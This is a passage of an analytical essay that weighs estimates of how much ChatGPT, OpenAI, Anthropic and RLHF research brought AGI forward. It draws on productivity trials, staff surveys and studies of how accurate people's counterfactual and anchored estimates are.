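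If investment doubles every year, 2 percent more money makes spending reach each level about a week and a half sooner, and 5 percent more makes it about three and a half weeks sooner. If money drives half of progress, and the other half depends on things money can't speed up, AGI comes roughly one to two weeks sooner. Under the same assumption, if investment grows by only 30 percent a year, AGI comes two to five weeks sooner. Christiano's conversion is therefore reasonable, but it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

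He estimated that the release's total effect was somewhat higher, at one to four weeks, because he thought ChatGPT had also sped up AI in other ways.

The critic guessed that ChatGPT's $10 billion would be three to five times as powerful as ordinary AI money, because a good part of it would go directly towards AGI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives roughly 3 to 10 weeks. This assumes that the speedup grows in proportion to effective money. Diminishing returns change the result little at this scale, because even the largest case, $50 billion on top of $200 billion, gives a speedup less than 10% below the proportional estimate in the formula above.

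Linearity would fail more seriously if the money changed companies' goals, for instance by drawing Google into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. The critic had something like this in mind and added a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, which raised the estimate from 3–10 weeks to 8–16. A 10 percent chance of an extra year, for example, would add about five weeks on average, which is roughly the size of that increase. So perhaps half of the critic's estimate comes from a scenario the critic considered unlikely, and the most likely effect could be well under eight weeks.

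In the end, the two sides' estimates were only a few weeks apart, but this agreement is less reassuring because both started from the same $10 billion. Someone who credits ChatGPT with most of the boom that followed would start from a much larger sum. But that person would have to explain why GPT-4, which OpenAI released only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, would not have set off much the same boom.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

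Christiano was judging a field he had helped create. He worked on the first RLHF project at OpenAI in 2017, and his manager there, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start. He later led the team that made the method nearly ready for products. He wrote his post to defend this work.

In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three and a half years is about four days. But the percentage is itself a guess about his share of the field's progress, and if it is ten times too low, he brought powerful AI forward by weeks.

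The critic thought RLHF mattered far more, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Half of 8–16 weeks is 4–8 weeks, although Christiano was only one of the people responsible for RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success without RLHF by training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have been persuaded not to. The critic pointed out that Anthropic, the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system, consisted largely of the same people.

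Shortly afterwards, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney provided a rough comparison. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly that the critic considered it economically unviable and concluded that RLHF had made the difference. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that even older models without RLHF did not. A similar product released by a similar company without RLHF would be about the best observed baseline available, but the participants did not know how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

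Christiano's low estimate reflects well on him, but he also made a concession against his own interest. He thought the best argument that people like him had done harm was that safety-minded researchers, himself included, had helped to train language models at all.

### Why one commenter said years and another said six months

The largest estimate came in response to a defence of OpenAI. Andrew Critch, who has spent his career trying to reduce the risk of human extinction, argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that people were vilifying the company too much. He thought OpenAI had made the world safer on balance, mainly by releasing products that let the public see what was coming.

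A commenter disagreed. The commenter thought OpenAI was better than most companies that might have taken its place, perhaps better than 90 percent of them, but not by enough to make up for "burning 3 to 7 years of the timeline". The commenter guessed that ChatGPT-like capabilities would have arrived that much later if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and had not invested in RLHF. The commenter believed that few organisations could have tried either, and that fewer would have.

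Another commenter in the same discussion thought Google and others were probably only about six months from releasing similar products. Both commenters could be right. By late 2022, GPT-3 had been public for more than two years, and Google had trained PaLM, which may have been the world's most powerful language model for a time. Without ChatGPT, Google would still have had PaLM and everything it had learned from OpenAI's papers. But if OpenAI had never made GPT-3, Google would have had to discover for itself that very large language models were worth the expense.

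Google opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Because Google was responding to ChatGPT, this shows how fast it could move under pressure, but not when it would have released a chatbot without that pressure.

Some evidence makes it plausible that GPT-3 would have taken much longer to arrive without OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the best chips available, when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders declined until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such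 a project without saying exactly what it would be good for. A critic of Anthropic who relies on Hao's reporting guesses that OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years.

A three-year delay is more plausible than a seven-year one, which would mean that nobody built anything like ChatGPT until late 2029. Google researchers had already invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on, and better chips would have made it possible for more laboratories to run the experiment each year.

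### Whether compute or ideas hold up AGI

The commenter who gave three to seven years described this as lost time for making AGI safe, treating a delay to chatbots as a delay to AGI. The commenter recognised that whether this is right depends on what limits progress, and described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, AGI arrives as soon as computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever researchers do. OpenAI could then bring chatbots forward by years without bringing AGI forward, and the world would have longer to study chatbots before AGI arrived. In the second, AGI requires a series of ideas, one after another, and computing power does not matter, so finding one idea five years early brings everything after it forward by five years.

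The commenter thought that the real world was closer to the one where ideas matter, and that language models come a roughly predictable time before AGI because they are useful enough to drive its development. Without that last assumption, the figure of three to seven years applies only to chatbots, not to AGI.

In a slightly more realistic version, AGI needs both the ideas and the computing power, and arrives when the later of the two is ready. Suppose OpenAI's bet meant that the ideas were ready in 2031 instead of 2036. If enough computing power is affordable by 2028, AGI comes five years sooner. If it isn't affordable until 2034, AGI comes only two years sooner, and if it isn't affordable until 2040, the bet makes no difference to the date.

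In practice each can partly make up for the other, since a weaker method may work with more chips. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which a number, ρ, sets how easily one input replaces another:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × research effort^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The inputs start at 1 and are weighted equally for simplicity. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can achieve. If ρ is −0.2, even unlimited research effort can make progress at most 32 times faster, and *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about 30 for the same case. That article is about whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, but ρ matters here too. It quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knows of no good estimate of how strongly ideas and experiments depend on each other in AI research.

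Uncertainty about ρ matters much more for decisions that change research effort a lot. If a decision increases research effort by 10 percent, the formula gives a 4 to 5 percent faster pace whether ρ is −0.2 or −5. If it quadruples research effort, the pace rises by 90 percent when ρ is −0.2 but by 15 percent when ρ is −5. Two people who assume different values of ρ could therefore agree to within a week or so on how much a product release sped up AI, yet disagree by years on the effect of a company that changed how the whole field works.

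The main limit on AI progress has probably also shifted over time, from ideas toward chips. An AI researcher recalled in 2024 that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. GPT-3 changed this by showing that training a larger model was enough to get better results. If that is right, OpenAI scaled up its models when the field was short of ideas and released ChatGPT when the field was shorter of chips, so the scaling would have mattered much more than the release.

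However, OpenAI's main idea was to use much more computing power, and anyone who had that idea later would have had cheaper chips. Christiano similarly expects that if people avoid scaling for a while, they will scale faster afterwards, because they will start from a lower level of spending. A laboratory that first trained a model like GPT-3 in 2025 might have trained one like GPT-4 within months. If so, a delay of several years to ChatGPT would have shrunk by the time of AGI, perhaps to a year or two.

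The investment calculation cannot show that a single release brought AGI forward by years. At 3 to 10 weeks for every $10 billion, bringing AGI forward by three years would take about $160–520 billion, compared with the $200–500 billion that the critic thought the whole field was investing. A linear calculation is unreliable at that scale, but it shows how much investment one would have to attribute to ChatGPT. Anyone who believes OpenAI brought AGI forward by years needs to argue that it supplied ideas others would have taken years to find or believe in.

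### Three to five months for Anthropic

In mid-2023, a commenter on another post, which set out a plan for reducing AI risks, guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had led to two significant product features and shortened the time to advanced AI by three to five months. Most of the three to five months came from the commenter's belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. The commenter argued that OpenAI could have taken its time without Anthropic, because no other company had released models as good as theirs.

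The post's author replied that releasing a product some months early was weak grounds for concluding that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive early by the same amount. The commenter thought that, if anything, it would arrive even earlier, because early releases attract money and talent, and AI then speeds up its own development.

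The author objected that the companies that mattered most already had enough money to go at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Investors may also respond to how capable AI is rather than how long ago they first noticed it, in which case holding ChatGPT back for a few months would have changed little, provided GPT-4 came out on the same day and was just as impressive. The author also argued that impressive products were almost bound to appear before transformative AI, and that bringing them forward by three months should not bring anything else forward by more than three months. An earlier release also gave politicians an earlier warning, which could lead to regulation that slows AI down.

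These objections are good, though the author thought the truth about investors was somewhere in the middle. Christiano's figures allow a rough conversion from earlier products to earlier AGI. He thought that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and that without it, GPT-4 probably would have alerted people to AI 15 weeks later. On these numbers, each week by which a product comes early brings AGI forward by 0.07 to 0.27 weeks, so products that come three to five months early bring it forward by about one to six weeks. Most of the apparent gap between the commenter's estimate and Christiano's disappears when both are measured by the effect on AGI.

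It remains doubtful whether Anthropic caused OpenAI to hurry, and whether the effect was three to five months. Amodei denied that Anthropic caused that winter's acceleration, and the commenter offered no evidence from inside OpenAI.

### Whether others would have done it soon

The low estimates depend on the assumption that others would soon have done the same work. Christiano thought people were increasingly certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. Conjecture replied that markets are efficient only when many informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT, few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. Other researchers may not have thought of an idea that seemed obvious to one of them.

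Conjecture's best example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training models to do it, and the models improved significantly. If an idea that costs almost nothing to try can go largely unnoticed for years, it could have taken at least as long for someone else to build a model as expensive as GPT-3.

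Conjecture's objection is a strong argument about the years before ChatGPT, and it supports a large effect for GPT-3. It is weaker for decisions made since, because many well-funded companies now look for exactly this kind of improvement, so it does little to show that a new model in 2026 would have a large effect.

Another commenter argued that if somebody else would have developed RLHF later anyway, Christiano's research had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. His defense of his research depends partly on this, because he argues that an early start on RLHF let safety researchers move on to harder problems. By the same reasoning, an early start does harm when it also makes AI more profitable. Christiano accepts that the benefit has to be weighed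 against this harm, and thinks the work sped up AI by a matter of days. He and Conjecture therefore agree that an early start matters, but disagree about how early it was.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The range of estimates has not narrowed, because later writers have mostly avoided giving numbers. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2025 or later, answers "at least a little", though not that much. Its author thinks Anthropic still puts some pressure on OpenAI to rush out products, but that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened the time to AGI significantly. This fits the view that helping to start the race matters more than continuing to take part in it.

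The most precise recent measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's own pace had doubled, but one cannot estimate from this how much sooner AGI will arrive because of the company.

Outsiders can't check METR's figure in much detail either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Even those who saw the evidence could interpret it in several ways. Anthropic's reason for the cuts implies that it knows things its rivals have not yet worked out and that would speed them up. This is some evidence against the view that others would do everything Anthropic does at about the same time.

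In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further than METR's findings. She thinks Anthropic has already reached what its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, where progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

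This kind of compounding would still not lengthen ChatGPT's head start, but it would leave less time for extra investment to have an effect. Estimates that assume many years of faster spending would therefore be too high. Compounding would also limit how much any company can still change when AGI arrives. If AGI is a year away and Anthropic's departure would slow the whole field by 10 percent, the departure would delay AGI by about six weeks.

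## Studies that check people's own counterfactual estimates against a control group

Researchers can check people's counterfactual estimates on questions smaller than the history of AI. They give a treatment to randomly chosen people, ask them what would have happened without it, and compare their answers with the outcomes of a control group. In studies of programmers, business owners and job seekers, participants often overestimated the treatment's effect, and some could not tell who had gained most from it.

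### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR ran the best-known of these studies in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

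Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a change in time:

effect of AI = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden − 1

The study adjusted for task difficulty using the developers' own forecasts. AI slowed the developers down, although they had expected it to save them time and still thought after the study that it had.

| Estimate | Change in completion time | What becomes of a 60-minute task |
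|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts, beforehand | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers did not have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so they could have stopped using it if they had known it was slowing them down.

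The participants had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Someone who knows the AI industry well can likewise be badly wrong about one company's effect on it.

It is not so surprising that the developers still missed the slowdown after doing the tasks. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. To notice the slowdown, a developer would have had to compare two small sets of different tasks, some of which took minutes and others hours. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel quicker. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

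The outside experts did even worse, although Becker and colleagues had told them how the study worked and offered most of them up to $50, and some up to $100, for an accurate forecast. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies. The economists' and machine learning experts' forecasts were within one percentage point of each other, and both were off by almost 60 points. Their agreement is less reassuring than usual because both groups had probably seen the same impressive demonstrations and the same earlier studies, most of which had found that AI sped programmers up.

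With only 16 developers, the measurement is imprecise, and the confidence interval runs from a 2 percent slowdown to a 39 percent slowdown. But even if the true slowdown was 2 percent, the developers' estimate afterwards would still be off by 22 points.

A more serious objection is that the developers chose which tasks to submit. One of them admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. A commenter thought this sounded like a search for reasons to dismiss the result. The objection is valid for estimates of how much AI helped these developers in all their work, but it doesn't explain why they misjudged AI's effect on the tasks they did submit.

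People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Freelance programmers who used Copilot completed a standard exercise 56 percent faster than those who did not, but guessed that it had made them about 35 percent more productive. The exercise, a very basic web server, suited AI unusually well. Each freelancer also did it only once, so none had done it both with and without Copilot.

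Overestimates still seem more common in research on programming. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that favourable results were most common when researchers asked people for their impressions. Objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results. This gap may arise partly because people who say AI makes them more productive mean something other than speed.

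### A control group that would not work without AI

The 2025 slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that can carry out whole tasks by themselves. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18 percent for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

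METR does not trust these numbers, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, and could no longer say how long a task had taken.

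For example, suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on ordinary tasks and 60 percent on the tasks that suit it best, which take up a third of a developer's hours. If the developer submits only ordinary tasks, the trial finds a saving of 10 percent, when the real saving across all the work is about 27 percent. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

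METR is considering several ways to fix the experiment, each with drawbacks. It could pay people more to take part in a short, intense trial. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would prevent participants from choosing their own but would be less like their real work. Or it could assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people would refuse to join. Experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of newer tools at Microsoft, notes that some trials that randomly gave developers AI in their normal jobs found no significant change in the number of code changes they completed, while another found a significant rise.

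Useful technologies are generally hard to test against a control group. When few people depend on a tool, researchers can easily find people willing to go without it, but its effect is small. By the time the effect is large enough to matter, hardly anyone is willing to be in the control group.

### What staff at AI companies say

AI companies mostly ask their employees how much AI speeds them up. In August 2025, Anthropic employees reported that they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. A few months later, 16 employees estimated that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 made them between 30 and 700 percent more productive, with an average of about 150 percent. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that technical staff thought the new Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is a geometric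 mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers.

These surveys asked different groups of people, so they don't establish how fast the gains grew. They may not even establish the gains themselves. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey was of little use as evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, METR had doubts about how the questions divided and framed the topic, and METR had found in its own research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

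Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, not four, because new ideas also need computing power to test them. In the first weeks after employees got access to Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company looked into each claim, it found a real contribution that was smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic noted that it had followed up mainly on favourable claims, so the errors it found were bound to be in one direction. Even so, insiders with full access to the facts had credited the model with work that was partly their colleagues'.

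Outsiders were sceptical of the fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times instead. Estimates depend heavily on whether people are asked how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or how much faster they would have to work without AI to be just as useful to the company. The first question usually gives a larger number, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

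The article also gives a formula for converting the second number into faster AI progress:

pace of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

The final third is the progress that comes from training models on more chips, which faster staff do not affect. AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast if staff are four times as fast, and about 1.2 times as fast if they are 1.55 times as fast. The exponent is uncertain. With values between 0.3 and 0.7, described in the article as somewhat plausible, a fourfold speed-up of staff could make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic thought staff would need to gain about ten times as much as they reported, or roughly 40-fold, for progress to double, while the article's estimate is about fivefold. So even people who agreed on how much AI helps each employee would disagree about how much it helps the company, and they would still need to work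 out the company's effect on the field.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics and managers, asking separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. For example, suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), so the researcher can truthfully claim to be nearly four times as fast. But the website may be worth very little, and without AI the researcher would have done something else. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked.

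METR also doubts these answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views about AI. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected and underestimated their gains.

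Looking back a year later, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial, run at about that time, had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, which is equivalent to working 1.3 times as fast. The respondents thus remembered a gain similar to the one those developers had expected, rather than a slowdown like the one Becker and colleagues measured. However, most respondents did other kinds of work, where AI may really have helped.

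Companies also measure their staff's output, but without a control group. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers completed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic assumptions such an increase means coding agents more than doubled each researcher's total output. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions, one of which is that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that assumption, because developers who could use AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, yet took longer to finish.

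Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce, by hand, each change to the public source code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By these estimates, a single contributor completed more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. If the estimates are roughly right, that is hard to explain unless AI is helping a great deal. But nobody did the same work by hand, so this baseline is also a judgment, though one made by AI.

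In June 2026, Anthropic found that AI was speeding up its work, mostly in carrying out engineering and less in research judgment, but was well short of doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September reached a similar conclusion and quoted METR's suspicion that the fourfold productivity gain staff estimated in April was too high. METR found in October that Anthropic's pace had doubled within a year, but this doesn't confirm the staff's estimate, because METR compared the company's progress with the year before, while staff compared their own productivity with what it would have been without AI.

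### Nigerian entrepreneurs and American job seekers

The research on programmers concerns a tool that keeps changing. Economists have studied more settled treatments and followed people for longer.

The Nigerian government ran a national business plan competition that gave winners about $50,000 each, a very large sum for a small firm there. It chose about 700 of the winners at random and gave them $34 million in total. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, used this random selection to measure the effects of winning over five years. Winning made people more likely to start a firm and keep it going, and raised sales, profits and employment.

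For *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie also asked winning applicants to imagine that they had lost, and losing applicants to imagine that they had won. Each estimated the percent chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have, and their monthly sales. The losers were fairly accurate about their chance of running a firm, but greatly overestimated how much winning would have helped them grow. The winners overestimated the effect of winning on both their chance of running a firm and their growth.

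Even the losers' one accurate estimate, of whether they would be running a firm if they had won, may not reflect much insight. McKenzie points out that the effect of winning on running a firm was close to the highest possible. Suppose 90 out of 100 winners have a firm. A loser who says "I would certainly have one" is then off by only 10 points, and needs to know nothing about business to get that close. Sales have no such ceiling, and people's estimates of them were badly wrong. Estimating how much sooner AGI will arrive because of a company is more like estimating sales.

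The winners overestimated what the grant had done for them and so underestimated how well they would have done on their own. Vanity doesn't easily explain that mistake. They may have found it difficult to imagine how else they would have raised money, or how hard they would have worked without the prize. People who imagine AI without OpenAI could make the same mistake if they forget what its researchers and investors would have done instead.

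McKenzie also checked whether applicants' answers at least identified the groups that gained most from winning, and found that they did not. If people overestimated every effect by half, their estimates would still distinguish large effects from small ones, and researchers could correct the error. Correction helps much less when the ranking is also wrong.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, found the same problem among US job seekers. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly chose which of about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites could join a federal job training programme. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better in one.

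Smith and colleagues found no relationship between whether participants said the programme had helped them and estimates of how much it had. They estimated the effects in two ways. One was to group people by characteristics such as age and education, then compare participants with controls in each group. The other was to compare each participant with the person at the same earnings rank in a control group of the same size, for example the tenth-highest earner in each. This assumes that the programme does not change people's earnings order. Both methods rest on imperfect assumptions, and random errors in the estimates would also hide a weak relationship.

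People were more likely to praise the programme if they had received more services, were doing well, or were doing much better than before. None of these measures the programme's effect. People tend to sign up for training when they have just lost a job, and many would soon have found another one anyway. Suppose a participant's earnings rise from $500 a month to $1,200, while those of similar people in the control group rise from $500 to $1,150. The participant sees an improvement of $700, but the programme caused only $50 of it.

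People can easily make this mistake about ChatGPT. Investment in AI rose enormously after the release, and a person who credits ChatGPT with most of the rise is comparing before with after. Christiano objects that GPT-4 would soon have set off much the same boom, just as the control group's earnings would have risen too. The high visibility of OpenAI and Anthropic is the counterpart to the amount of help people received, because observers may credit the companies with more influence for that reason alone.

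Organisations still rely on such answers because asking participants is much cheaper than running an experiment. A later book by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, extended the comparison to two more American employment programmes.

### From a two-hour task to a whole industry

The people in these studies had several advantages over anyone judging how much OpenAI or Anthropic accelerated AI. The developers did many small tasks and could see how long each one took. The entrepreneurs and job seekers were describing their own lives. Most participants also had little reason to deny that the treatment had an effect, whereas an AI company accused of starting a dangerous race may have a strong one. If people misjudge a two-hour task, they are unlikely to be reliable about a one-time event that involved hundreds of companies and whose effects are still unfolding.

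The size of the error in one setting can't be applied to another. The developers misjudged AI's effect on task time by about 40 percentage points, but that figure can't be converted into an error in weeks about the arrival of AGI. The direction of the error is also uncertain. Most people in these studies overestimated effects, which is some reason to doubt outsiders who say ChatGPT brought AGI years closer. But the Copilot users underestimated theirs, and an insider with something to lose might do the same. Until researchers know when people overestimate and when they underestimate, it seems better to widen the range around an estimate than to cut the estimate by a fixed proportion.

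None of these studies tested whether people can predict how rivals respond, which is the hardest part of the question about companies. When the coin flip prevented a developer from using AI, no competitor stepped in to finish the task sooner. McKenzie's losers are a good guide to what would have happened to the winners only if the winners did not take customers from them. Estimating OpenAI's effect also requires predicting whether Google would have released a chatbot within months without OpenAI, and someone who made accurate estimates in these studies could still predict this poorly.

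The participants also reasoned less carefully than some of the people who have argued about ChatGPT. Christiano and his critic broke their estimates into amounts of money, shares of investment and rates of growth, so each could find where the other had gone wrong. Nobody can do that when a developer says only "AI saves me about 20 percent." Working through the steps plausibly improves such estimates, but these studies did not test that, and the result can still depend heavily on a single uncertain step, as it does in Redwood Research's formula.

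The results on ranking may matter most for arguments about AI, because many of those arguments compare events, for instance by claiming that founding OpenAI mattered more than releasing ChatGPT. The entrepreneurs' and job seekers' estimates did not show who had gained most. One likely reason is lack of practice, since each entrepreneur won or lost the competition only once. People judging OpenAI's effect also have only one case to learn from, and they have no losing applicants to compare it with.

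## Anchoring and question wording in expert estimates

Even experts are exposed to anchoring when they have no comparable case to learn from, because they still have to start an estimate somewhere. In surveys of AI researchers, question wording has also moved the expected date of human-level AI by decades, which suggests that an effect of a few weeks would be hard to detect.

### A wheel of fortune and a listing price

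Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Participants had watched the number come from a wheel, so they had good reason to ignore it. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

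In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested anchoring on estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. The agents toured a house and read information packets that differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $83,900 valued the house at about $75,000 on average, while those who saw $65,900 valued it at about $68,000. Each extra dollar in the listing price added about 41 cents to the valuation. The effect was similar in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, where a number 55 points higher raised the median estimate by 20 points. The agents had more reason to use the number they saw, because a listing price may reflect something the owner knows.

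Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions, on matters such as the height of Mount Everest, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found larger effects than the original study. Other kinds of anchoring experiment have replicated less well. When economists repeated an experiment on how much money people want for listening to unpleasant noises, they found a much smaller effect.

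In the anchoring experiments that replicate well, people must first say whether the answer is above or below the anchor. Someone who has only seen a figure for AI acceleration may therefore be less affected than someone who has debated whether it is too high. Christiano and his critic may have been more affected, because they spent much of their exchange arguing about the $10 billion figure.

### Starting from the date that actually happened

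People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, but not nearly far enough.

Anchors that people choose themselves seem to work differently from those they are given. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked Americans when George Washington became president. Many started from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, which they knew was too early, and moved later until they reached a year that seemed plausible. They usually stopped short of the right answer, 1789. When somebody else supplies the number, people may not know which way to move, and considering whether it is right tends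 to bring to mind reasons why it could be. Epley and Gilovich found that warnings and payments made people move further from their own anchors but not from supplied ones. Later experiments by other psychologists suggest that payment helps with both kinds of anchor if people know which way to move.

Judges of OpenAI's effect are much like the people who started from 1776. They know that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and have to estimate how much later a similar product would have appeared without it. Suppose a judge considers any date from February 2023 to February 2025 plausible. If the judge moves forward from November 2022 and stops at the first plausible date, the estimated acceleration is three months. The middle of the range would give 15 months. Zero effect could also be an anchor. Someone who starts by assuming that the release changed nothing, and then thinks of reasons why it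 mattered, may stop too soon.

Both of these starting points would make the acceleration look smaller than it was, though this is an inference from questions about presidents and multiplication, and no study appears to have tested it on counterfactual dates. A judge who starts instead with the whole AI boom since 2022, and deducts what would have happened anyway, is likely to deduct too little and so overstate the acceleration. McKenzie's prize winners may have done this when they overestimated the grant's effect, if they started from how much their firms had grown.

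Anchoring also affects judgments about whether somebody else would have done the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row when 90 percent of the marbles were red to betting on drawing one once when half were red. The first bet wins 48 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. Most also preferred the 50 percent bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries when 10 percent were red, which wins 52 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute these choices to people staying too close to the 90 percent or 10 percent they started from.

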